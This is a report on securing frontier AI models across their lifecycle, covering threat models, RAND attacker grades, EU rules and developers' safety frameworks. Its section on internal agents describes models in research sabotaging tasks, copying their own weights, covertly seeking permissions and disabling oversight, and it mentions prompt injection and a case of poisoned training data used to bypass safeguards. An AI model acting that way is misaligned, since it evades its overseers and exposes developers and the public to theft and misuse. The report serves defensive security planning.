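# Security assurance across the development lifecycle of frontier AI models and its role in systemic risk

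## What is protected, and what systemic risk means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, which are expensive to train but cheap to copy. Securing a model means preventing others from stealing it, altering it or using it without permission, from the collection of its training data to the deletion of its last copy. Security assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that this protection achieves its stated goal. The field takes most of its methods from ordinary software security, and some of them don't work well for trained models.

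### The parts of a model

Training starts with very large collections of text, code, images and other material. The developer's training code runs this data through the model on a cluster of specialised chips and gradually adjusts the model's weights, a vast set of numbers, until the model predicts the data well. Further training, called fine-tuning, then shapes how the model behaves. In one common method, people compare the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide the training. Finally, the developer deploys the model in a service, where it answers requests under standing instructions, often with filters on its inputs and outputs.

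Attackers have a different reason to want each part. Someone who can alter the training data, the training code or the reward model can change what the model learns. Thieves want the weights most, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The weights are also easy to carry, since a trillion of them at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one pocket-sized drive. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. They are found in code, documents and people's heads, and a rival with enough chips could use them to build an equal model without stealing the weights. Access to the computing systems gives an attacker a way to reach all the other parts.

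Anyone with an account can use the finished service. According to the international guidelines of November 2023, reproduced in Digital Watch's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), an attacker may be able to reconstruct what a model does by querying it. The guidelines also cover assets that are easy to forget, such as logs, user feedback and the developer's assessments of unsafe capabilities. An attacker could use a report on how a model failed its safety tests to make it fail again.

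Models are also harder to inspect than ordinary software. In *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the difficulty to a blurred line between code and data, noting that the weights take their final form only after training and that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that static analysis, which searches a program's text for errors, can find bugs in the training algorithm but not in the model itself.

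### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers group what can go wrong by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts these in plain terms, saying that AI systems should keep sensitive data from unauthorised people, work as intended and be available when needed.

Confidentiality fails when an intruder copies the weights. Integrity fails when someone poisons the training data by planting material in it so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker chose. Availability fails when an attacker sends prompts that use so much computing power that legitimate users get no answer.

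These failures differ in how well a developer can recover from them. A developer can restore a service that has gone down. It can also replace a poisoned model with an earlier version, but only if somebody notices the poisoning and knows which version is clean, and both are difficult when nobody can read how the model works. The theft of weights can't be undone, because the thief keeps the copy. This explains why so much of the work on frontier models concerns confidentiality, although the integrity of training also needs protection.

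### Safety, security and assurance

A safety mitigation limits the harm a model does when people use it through its intended channels. A security mitigation stops people from stealing, altering or using the model, or the systems around it, without permission. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 covers them in separate commitments. The code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show compliance with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the text of both commitments.

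Suppose a developer has a model that could give real help to someone designing a pathogen. The developer has trained it to refuse requests for such help and has secured the weights.

When a user with an ordinary account finds a phrasing that gets past a model's refusals, this is a failure of safety rather than security. No one has taken the weights, and the developer can close the account and retrain the model. A contractor who copies the weights to a private drive causes a security failure. Every safety mitigation on the official service still works, but none protects anyone from the copy, because the contractor can run it without the filters and fine-tune the refusals away.

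Assurance can fail even if neither of these things happens. Suppose a developer has encrypted the weights and set an alarm to go off if anyone copies them to an outside device, but nobody has ever tested the alarm, no outsider has reviewed the system, and the logs go back only one week. Even if no one has taken anything, the developer has no good grounds for saying so. Booth and colleagues call a record that supplies such grounds an artifact. One example they give is an attestation that states where a training dataset came from and confirms that it is intact. An assurance case is a written argument that links this kind of evidence to a claim about the system and to the assumptions behind the claim. The claim must meet the security goal, which is the developer's statement of which attackers its protection should stop.

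Whether a measure counts as safety or security depends more on its purpose than on its technique. Under the Code, filtering training data to prevent undesirable behaviour is a safety mitigation, while checking the same data for signs of tampering is a security mitigation. A model that copies its own weights out of the developer's systems is the hardest case to classify. Its behaviour is a safety problem, but the result is exfiltration, the movement of protected data out of the systems meant to hold it. The Code treats this as an insider threat, a category that covers people and AI systems with legitimate access and includes accidental leaks.

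### Systemic risk in EU law

Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines "systemic risk" by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which is roughly the line of businesses and users from the model's developer outwards. Article 3(2) defines "risk" itself as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

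In finance, systemic risk is the danger that one institution's failure will drag down others and, with them, the whole system. The AI Act uses the term differently and requires no such chain. A single group misusing a single model could be enough, if the harm were large and stemmed from the model's frontier capabilities. In the Code, cascading harm is only a contributing characteristic, alongside speed, irreversibility and the power of a few actors to do disproportionate damage.

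The definition refers to the most advanced models, so what it covers changes as they improve. An ability that was specific to the frontier two years ago may be common today. The Act's numerical threshold, however, stays fixed until someone updates it. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This presumption is weaker than a finding that the model carries systemic risk. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs of the drafting group wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would carry these obligations, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold.

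Developers who sign the Code look for systemic risks through a structured process, and they must always include four that the drafters specified:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance where a model makes such weapons much easier to design, acquire or use.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, which a model could enable by finding vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them.
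- Harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among people who take high-stakes decisions.

Theft affects all of these risks, though not equally. It contributes directly to weapons and cyber offence risks, because a thief gets the dangerous ability without the refusals. It also contributes to loss of control, because a developer cannot shut down a copy it does not hold. Manipulation depends more on reach, so a thief would still have to find an audience. The Code lists vulnerability to exfiltration and poor infrastructure security among the possible sources of systemic risk. Developers often set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protection.

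### From secure software to secure AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for government and industry, released version 1.1 of its Secure Software Development Framework in February 2022. The framework groups its practices under four tasks: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. It is based on "shifting left", which means dealing with security as early in development as possible, because a flaw is easier to fix before other components depend on it. This matters even more for models, because developers have no reliable way to remove something a model has learned, whereas a programmer can quickly correct a faulty line of code.

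The first global guidelines for developing AI securely followed in November 2023. The NCSC wrote the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development with its American counterpart, CISA, and 21 other agencies and ministries. CISA (2023) counted 23 cybersecurity organisations as co-signatories. The guidelines build on NIST's framework and cover the four stages of design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They ask providers to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, who usually cannot see enough of a system to judge it themselves. They are mainly for firms that host a model or access one through an external API, a much larger group than frontier developers. They cover the right topics for a frontier developer but do not specify how much protection is enough against a capable state.

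NIST published its own adaptation in July 2024. Booth and colleagues added AI-specific recommendations to the framework and some new tasks, including protecting weights from unauthorised access and confirming the integrity of training data before use. They rate protecting weights as high priority, recommend allowing only indirect access to them, and suggest that developers consider barring all human access. The profile covers development but not deployment or operation. They describe it as a starting point to adapt, not a checklist, so a developer's statement that it "follows" the profile means little unless readers know which practices the developer left out. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) have since drafted a revision of the underlying framework, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*. NIST counts two new practices in the draft, one on continuous improvement and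 one on reliable updates.

Industry has set out a baseline of its own. The Frontier Model Forum is a body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational practices draws on what its member firms publish and on talks with their security staff. Most of it would be familiar in a bank:

- least privilege: each person and program gets only the access the work requires;
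- quorum-based access: two or more administrators must act together on critical operations;
- separation of duties: no one person or team can carry out an operation with broad impact on the whole system;
- zero trust: the network keeps checking users and devices, even those already inside it;
- defence in depth: several layers of control, so that one failure does not compromise the system.

The brief also recommends encrypting weights, monitoring for insider threats, rehearsing incident response, and hiring or training a red team, a group authorized to look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it. The Forum presents these measures as a starting point that may not suit every firm.

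Defence in depth is the easiest principle for firms to satisfy on paper. Ee and colleagues illustrate it with an American bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and a single switch prevented the detonation. Layers help only if one event cannot defeat several of them. If one administrator account controls encryption, access lists and logs, an attacker who takes over that account gets through all three apparent layers.

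### The work, stage by stage

Ee and colleagues divide the development of a frontier model into six phases, adapted from an OECD scheme. The table uses these phases and adds retirement, because under the Code a developer's security duties last until it publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them.

| Stage | What the developer does | Security activity |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Sets the model's scope, architecture and computing needs | Write a threat model; set security requirements; invite outside review |
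| Collect and process data | Gathers, cleans and filters training data | Record where data came from; check it for poisoning |
| Train and align | Trains the model, then fine-tunes its behaviour | Secure the cluster; restrict access to weights; watch the training systems for changes |
| Evaluate | Tests for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Isolate the tests; control testers' access; protect the results |
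| Release in stages | Opens the model to trusted users first, then more widely | Decide which details to withhold; harden the query interface |
| Operate and monitor | Runs and updates the service | Log activity; detect theft and misuse; respond to incidents |
| Retire | Withdraws the model | Find and securely delete every copy, or go on protecting it |

In practice the stages overlap. Developers evaluate a model while they are still training it, and they fine-tune it further after release. Someone can steal the weights long before release, so a security plan that starts at deployment does not protect them during development.

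### Three ways of organising the work

Some things are also easy to miss in a table like this one. Ee and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compare the lifecycle approach with two others from cybersecurity and conclude that developers need all three.

A functional approach starts from the jobs an organisation must always be doing. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists four: govern, map, measure and manage. The approach works well for matters that aren't tied to one stage of development, such as insider security or who has the authority to halt a project, and addressing these gives some protection even against unforeseen attacks. However, its guidance is general. NIST publishes a catalogue of more than 1,000 specific controls for ordinary cybersecurity, but in October 2023 Ee and colleagues found no comparable catalogue for frontier AI.

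A threat-based approach starts from the attacker's point of view. Its central tool is the threat model, an account of what is worth attacking, who might attack it, by what routes (the attack vectors) and with what result. The Code uses "risk modelling" for describing how a model might cause harm in the world, because "threat modelling" already has this narrower meaning in security. Defenders can draw on MITRE ATT&CK, a public database that in 2023 listed over 300 techniques under 14 attacker objectives, and on ATLAS, its smaller counterpart for machine learning. RAND's five grades of attacker, each with a matching level of protection, are also threat-based. Even ATT&CK, the more mature of the two databases, has limits. In a 2020 survey that Ee and colleagues cite, 81% of large and medium-sized enterprises used it, but only 57% of respondents called it helpful for finding gaps in their security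 tools.

If an engineer leaves a copy of the weights on a misconfigured server, a catalogue of attack techniques is a poor guide because no attacker has done anything yet. The lifecycle table has no obvious row for the mistake, which could happen at any point after training begins. A functional review of who keeps track of every copy would probably find it. The attacker's view works better for a patient intruder who works through a supplier's software, because each control can look sound to the people who installed it.

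Ee and colleagues advise starting with the functional approach, chiefly because NIST's framework is already detailed enough to use. They acknowledge that this is a reason of convenience. They also applied the functional and lifecycle frameworks to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. The commitments contained little on governance, on reviews that could hold back a release if a risk assessment had bad results, or on monitoring and incident response once a model was in use.

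## Working out who might attack and how

No developer can protect everything from everyone, so security planning starts with a threat model. The developer lists its assets, grades the possible attackers, identifies the routes open to them, judges how feasible each route is, and chooses which attackers to stop. The research organisation RAND (2024) worked through these steps for a single asset in *Securing AI Model Weights*, and others have since built on its attacker grades.

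RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers also reviewed academic papers, government documents and reports of past attacks. They drafted estimates, asked the experts to correct them, and held workshops where the experts could discuss the scores together. The estimates are therefore based on expert opinion and were not tested by running the attacks and counting how many succeeded.

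### Listing the assets

RAND focused on the weights for two reasons. First, they are the product of everything that went into the model, including a training run that reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and a thief needs little more than chips to use them. Second, they are easier to defend than the model's architecture or training data. The architecture, the plan of how the model's parts connect, is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many staff need to know it. Much of the training data is already public. The weights fill terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file.

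A developer has to list more assets than the weights. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds three kinds: research and software that would help a rival build an equal model, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that a rival could use to train an imitation. The draft comes from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from frontier companies. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the original method to know-how, for which it identifies 44 attack vectors.

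The choice of assets affects how a building must be constructed, because the draft standard sets different rules depending on whether the developer fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the loss of know-how. The list of assets also needs to record where each copy is kept, so that the team doesn't leave any unprotected by mistake.

### Grading the attackers

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity (OC), which combines skill, staff, time, money and existing access on one scale.

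| Grade | Resources for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
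| OC4 | 100 people with varied expertise, a year, up to $10 million, and a state's support | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, and a state's support | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

The grades describe operations, so one state can appear in two rows. According to RAND, a leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserves OC5 operations for only a handful of targets. A developer therefore has to consider how much a state would want its model, as well as how capable that state is.

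RAND's OC3 category includes both a gang of hackers and a senior researcher with a grudge, because a robust defence against either takes about the same investment. This grouping makes sense for budgeting, but the two have little in common and call for partly different defences. A company that associates OC3 with criminals might spend its whole budget on outer defences and overlook insiders.

### Listing the routes

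RAND's list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code;
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords;
- undermining the access control system itself;
- bypassing the main security system;
- attacks specific to AI;
- gaining access to isolated networks, or to data through eavesdropping and leaked signals;
- getting physical access to equipment;
- attacking through suppliers;
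- working on people, through bribery, extortion or planted staff.

The researchers looked for real attacks that had used each route. They included a few routes without public evidence, either because most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely, or because several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

Some routes need great skill, such as discovering and exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that neither the vendor nor the wider security community has found or fixed. Others need hardly any. For example, an intruder who can't get into the main store of weights may find a second copy on a less secure server. In "candidate placement", the attacker gets an accomplice hired. Prompt-triggered code execution is one of the AI-specific routes, in which text sent to the model causes the software around it to run the attacker's commands. RAND also mentions a $180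 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

Strength in one category gives no protection in another. Excellent encryption does nothing against a bribed administrator who holds the key.

### Judging which routes are feasible

RAND scored every route from 1 to 5 for every grade of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. The totals below count the scores in the published table.

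| Attacker | Routes with more than a 20% chance | Routes with more than a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 of 38 | 0 |
| OC2 | 15 | 2 |
| OC3 | 29 | 13 |
| OC4 | 37 | 18 |
| OC5 | 38 | 29 |

The number of available attack routes grows most between a lone professional and a criminal group or insider. Moving from OC4 to OC5, the top of the scale, adds only military takeover, but it makes many of the other routes far more likely to work. A developer that wants to stop the most determined states must therefore greatly strengthen its defenses on routes it already protects.

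Nine attack routes score 1 for everyone up to OC3 and higher for states, although RAND's text counts eight. They include armed break-in, candidate placement and side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signals such as a machine's radio emissions. Criminals and insiders do best with more ordinary methods. Social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and using a small foothold to gain wider permissions are the only two routes that score 5 at OC3.

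These scores assume that the target is an average technology company with only widely available protection, so a well-defended developer should expect lower scores. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. Each score also describes the most capable attacker in its grade. OC3 gets a 4 for finding and exploiting a zero-day, which may be right for a skilled gang but is a poor guide to what an angry employee in the finance department could do.

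The scores also apply to a single attempt. If each attempt by a route had a 20% chance of success, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a defender who notices one can block the next, but an attacker who keeps trying may still succeed by a route that scores 1.

### Choosing which attackers to stop

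RAND matches each grade of attacker with a security level (SL), which it defines by what the protection achieves:

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs.
- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic efforts by professionals.
- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates or insiders.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading states and similar institutions.
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the top-priority operations by the most capable of them.

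The promise gets weaker at the higher levels, and the wording for SL5 is much more cautious than the rest. SL2 also has a serious gap because its threat model leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

To decide which measures belong in which level, the researchers identified the weakest attacker that scored above 1 on each attack route. They placed defences against that route in the level with the same number as the attacker, and made adjustments after discussion with the experts. RAND presents the measures (covered in the section on access to the weights) as estimated minimum requirements and says that they form neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company that has implemented every SL3 measure still has to find out whether it can stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

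The EU's Code of Practice lets developers decide which attackers to defend against but requires a written security goal. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects, and must take account of the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have publicly committed to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. Developers also lack the classified intelligence that governments have about attackers, so they are least able to judge the threat from states, which they have most reason to fear.

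### What RAND's method leaves out

The method covers only theft, copying and imitation of the weights. It leaves out poisoned training data, attacks that take a service down, and misuse through an ordinary account. RAND states these limits clearly, but a developer that adopts the levels as its whole security policy will have the same gaps.

The most important omission is tampering. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that integrity, or protection against tampering, gets too little attention because the RAND report deals with confidentiality and the market already rewards companies for keeping services running. It cites a 2025 case in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way past the model's safeguards. The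 researcher acted alone and did not need access to DeepSeek's systems. This looks like the work of a low-level attacker on RAND's scale, but protection designed only to prevent theft of the weights would not have stopped it.

The scores also have weaknesses. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and they saw draft estimates in later rounds, which may have made their answers more alike. RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculated average. Experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and weaker attackers, but their views varied widely on physical intrusion, suppliers and human intelligence, and they differed more about states than about criminals. Most agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were. The scores are therefore least certain for the attackers that SL4 and SL5 should stop.

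If the scores are wrong, they are probably too low. Many state operations go on for years before anyone discovers them, and several of the national security experts said that most of the operations they knew about had never become public. States also reuse tools and staff, so each further attack costs them much less than one started from scratch. RAND also assumes that the state is foreign and acting in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect itself from its own government if that government were willing to use its powers against domestic companies.

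### The developer's own AI agents

Frontier developers now use their own models as agents that write code, run experiments and operate other software with little supervision. To do this, the agents need access to the systems they work on. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that this access makes them insiders under definitions the US government already uses. Those definitions require authorised access and actions that can do harm, but not bad intent. An agent that emails a secret file to the wrong address is therefore an insider risk, just as an employee would be.

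Their second argument concerns misalignment, where a model pursues goals that its developer or user did not intend. In research settings, models have sabotaged tasks, tried to copy their own weights elsewhere, covertly sought permissions and tried to disable oversight. Many of these tests put models under artificial pressure, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that such results don't show how a model will behave in real use. Misalignment still belongs in a threat model if the behaviour is possible and the model has the access to carry it out. Organisations limit what administrators can do for the same reason, without proof that any particular administrator is dishonest.

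The risk from models needs different controls from the risk from people, even if the damage may be the same, so calling the two "functionally indistinguishable" goes too far. Existing insider-threat programmes often refer to "a person" or to "personnel", and rely on background checks and on noticing staff who are in trouble. An AI agent has no employment history to check, and the threat of prison doesn't deter it. One model can also run as thousands of copies that share the same faults. If one copy writes a code change and another approves it, the approval may not be an independent check.

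An AI agent that acts as an attacker starts inside the system with valid credentials, so defences that only check who is logging in will not stop it. Bribery does not apply to an agent, but an outsider can get a similar result by hiding instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. Internal models also amplify the traditional insider threat, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out. An employee who lacks the skill to get round a control may have an agent that can.

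Passing a test can't be the only condition for giving an agent access, because an agent could behave well in tests and badly afterwards. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) claims that no test before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat", so detection has to rely on monitoring agents as they work. The claim is true by definition, because the survey uses the term only for agents that behave this way. Tests do catch other misaligned models, as the research that Pistillo and colleagues cite shows.

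It remains unclear how much extra protection is needed against misaligned or compromised models. Thiergart and colleagues treat them as a distinct insider threat, and judge that defences against them overlap substantially with defences against states. A physical limit on how much data can leave a building works the same way whoever is sending it. The overlap is weaker for sabotage, since an agent that quietly spoils an experiment doesn't need to send anything out. Their draft leaves measures specific to misaligned models for later versions.

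### A threat model for a fictional developer

Suppose a developer called Hollin has trained a frontier model whose weights take up two terabytes. Hollin keeps copies in three data centres, one its own and two rented. About 200 people have some access to the model. Fifteen can copy the weight files, 85 run experiments on machines that hold them, and the other 100 can only query the unreleased model through internal tools. Hollin's coding agents work with the permissions of whichever engineer starts them.

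The security team begins with the assets and finds an old checkpoint that is on nobody's list. The checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, is on a test machine at one of the rented sites. The team also sees that the figure of 200 is too low because it leaves out the agents. It then calculates that stealing two terabytes over an ordinary one-gigabit connection would take about four and a half hours, so an intruder could finish overnight.

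Next the team pairs attackers with routes. Its first draft has six entries, with RAND's scores where they exist.

| Attacker | Route | Result | RAND score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group (OC3) | Tricks one of the 15 into giving up a login | Copies the weights and sells them | 5 |
| Employee (OC3) | Takes the forgotten checkpoint from the test machine | Gives a rival most of the model's ability | 3 |
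| Industrial spy (OC3) | Bribes a technician at a rented site | Gets inside help to reach the weights | 4 |
| Foreign intelligence service (OC4) | Alters software that Hollin gets from a supplier | Has lasting, hidden access | 5 |
| Lone outsider | Plants text on websites that Hollin collects for training | Builds a hidden weakness into the next model | none |
| Hollin's own agent | Uses an engineer's permissions to copy files or switch off logging | Leaks the weights or hides a fault | none |

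The team uses the scores as a starting point. Hollin is better protected than RAND's average company, so the team lowers some scores and records why. It leaves the score for the forgotten checkpoint unchanged because the machine holding it has no protection other than obscurity. The team has to make its own estimates for the last two entries.

The team then chooses which attackers to stop. It can't yet defend against a foreign intelligence service, and it records that a standard operation by a leading state would probably succeed. Its security goal is that "Hollin's protection should stop a criminal group with ten professionals and $1 million, any one employee or contractor, and any of its own AI agents from copying, altering or using the weights without permission."

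Hollin's stated goal is specific enough that a red team with ten people and a budget could try to prove it false. A promise of "industry-leading security against sophisticated threats" would commit Hollin to nothing. The wording also shows what Hollin has left out. It covers "any one employee" but not two who collude, and it doesn't mention states. The goal corresponds roughly to SL3, with agents and tampering added. Whether SL3 is enough depends on what a thief could do with the model, which the threat model alone can't establish.

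### How threat models fail

Copying a threat model is easier than writing one, but a copy can miss threats specific to the company. A template for an online business will probably put the customer database first and treat Hollin's weights as an ordinary large file. It won't mention the rented sites or agents that use an engineer's permissions. Copying RAND's list would be better, but it would still miss the poisoned websites. RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's specific needs. A team can quickly check its threat model by replacing the company's name with a competitor's. If the document still reads as true, it isn't specific enough.

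Other threat models cover only outside hackers, although several of the best-known breaches in American government came from people with authorized access. Security products are marketed as protection against outsiders, and people find it unpleasant to list their colleagues as possible attackers. Pistillo and colleagues cite Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, and Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who passed secrets to a foreign state. Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, stole no secrets but denied others administrative control over parts of the city's network. A threat model limited to theft by outsiders would have missed both the attacker and the type of attack.

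Even a good threat model also goes out of date as attackers improve and the AI model becomes more worth stealing. RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warns that the scores for seven of the 38 routes could change very rapidly. Those seven are all five AI-specific routes, social engineering and password cracking. Since then, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced AI agents to scout targets, break in, move through networks and steal data. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources too. The grades in the 2024 RAND study, which Nevo led, can accommodate this because they compare what operations can do and use headcount only as a guide. One person whose agents do the work of ten professionals is already close to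 OC3, but a developer that counts only people would grade that attacker OC2 at most.

Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as models take over AI research, more of the models' value will come from work inside the company. This would also give states a stronger reason to steal them or to hold a rival back. An intelligence service that ignored Hollin's last model might make the next one a top target. Hollin's team therefore sets conditions for reopening the threat model: a more capable model, a new site or supplier, wider permissions for agents, or news that a weak attacker has used a route once thought to need a strong one.

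## Deciding how much protection a model needs, and by when

Developers tie the protection of a model to what the model can do. A model that writes passable marketing copy needs the security of an ordinary software company, while one that could help a novice build a biological weapon needs far more. Each developer therefore sets capability thresholds, assigns a security level to each, and tests its models against them. The weak point is timing, because developers can only test for an ability in a model that already exists. By then, the weights are on the developer's machines with whatever protection it had built beforehand.

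### From a test result to a security level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers models from its Google DeepMind laboratory. Google starts from a route to severe harm, such as a biological attack, and works out the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to it, which it calls a critical capability level. It runs a full assessment before a model's first release outside the company, and lighter checks after later rounds of training to see whether the model has changed enough to need another full assessment.

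Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, because a model could cross that level between two assessments. When a model reaches the threshold, Google prepares a response plan, which usually includes the security measures for the critical level. If Google judges that the model is still far from that level, it may move the threshold instead. This is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but outsiders would want an explanation of this decision more than any other.

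Tests can also miss abilities that a model has. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's compliance document for European and Californian rules, treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound, because better tools and prompts may reveal more abilities in the same model. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. For security this is the right way to err, since missing a threshold could lead to the weights being stolen, which is worse than spending money and engineering time on protection the model didn't need.

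Some thresholds give no warning, so they leave no time to build protection. Google recommends SL3 for a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" and has substantially sped up progress. Google can only observe this after its researchers have used the model for some time under weaker protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold, which is met when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. However, OpenAI pairs it with an earlier sign that leaves time to build protection, a research agent of superhuman ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also allows time to prepare, because it counts a doubling in the pace of progress that the company expects as well as one it has observed.

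### Four frameworks compared

The table shows what each developer ties to its main thresholds. Meta took a different approach from the other developers in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025. It asked whether a model would make a specific catastrophe possible and responded mainly by limiting who could use the model, without naming a grade of security. "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for a package of safeguards and security controls that it already applies.

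| Developer and edition | Threshold | Security | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better | Already in force |
| | Helps a well-resourced team develop new ones | At least ASL-3; roughly SL4 recommended for the whole industry | No unconditional commitment to SL4 |
| | Automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Ambitious security research and central logging; roughly SL4 recommended for the whole industry | No unconditional commitment to SL4 |
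| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Controls that meet OpenAI's High standard | During development |
| | "Critical" ability in the same areas | A standard OpenAI had yet to write | Before any further development |
| Google, April 2026 | Severe added harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | SL2+ | Before Google accepts the risk of further development or release |
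| | Has substantially accelerated AI progress | SL3 | As above |
| | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI | SL4, provided the whole field adopts it | As above |
| Meta, February 2025 | "High": significant help towards a catastrophe | Core research team only; protection against theft | No release until the risk falls |
| | "Critical": would uniquely enable a catastrophe | A few experts only; protection as far as practicable | Development stops |

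Google may accept less security than it recommends for a model if it judges the existing protection adequate, for example because it matches what other developers give similar models. If every developer used this comparison, none would have to improve on common practice. Google may also decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

Google created SL2+ by taking RAND's SL2 as a baseline and adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, such as background checks and a dedicated insider-risk team. That sounds close to SL3, which RAND designed to protect against criminal syndicates and insiders. But Google lists measures to prevent "unilateral access", where one person can reach the weights alone, only among those it may add at SL3. SL2+ is hard to assess from outside because it is meant to address insiders but doesn't clearly include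 this control.

Google's reason for stopping at SL2+ for weapons is also weak. Google argues that the people who would gain most from such a model have low to medium resources and probably lack an OC3 group's ability to steal it. This assumes that the thief and the user are the same. A criminal group with no interest in pathogens could steal the weights and publish them or sell them to someone who is interested.

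Google concedes that well-resourced states might want the model for cyberattacks, but it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage after a theft. It therefore considers higher security probably unwarranted, since it would hinder innovation. OpenAI would halt development at its Critical cyber threshold until it had written a suitable standard. Google's cyber threshold isn't equivalent to OpenAI's, but Google has defined no higher one, so SL2+ is the most its framework recommends for cyber risk. Choosing between the two positions requires judging whether defenders could repair their systems faster than a thief could use the stolen model.

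### Where commitments have tightened and loosened

Google's position is nonetheless stricter than before. The April 2026 edition raised the recommended security for weapons, cyber and manipulation to SL2+ and added a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. That edition was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, welcomes both changes but calls the new section on governance thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

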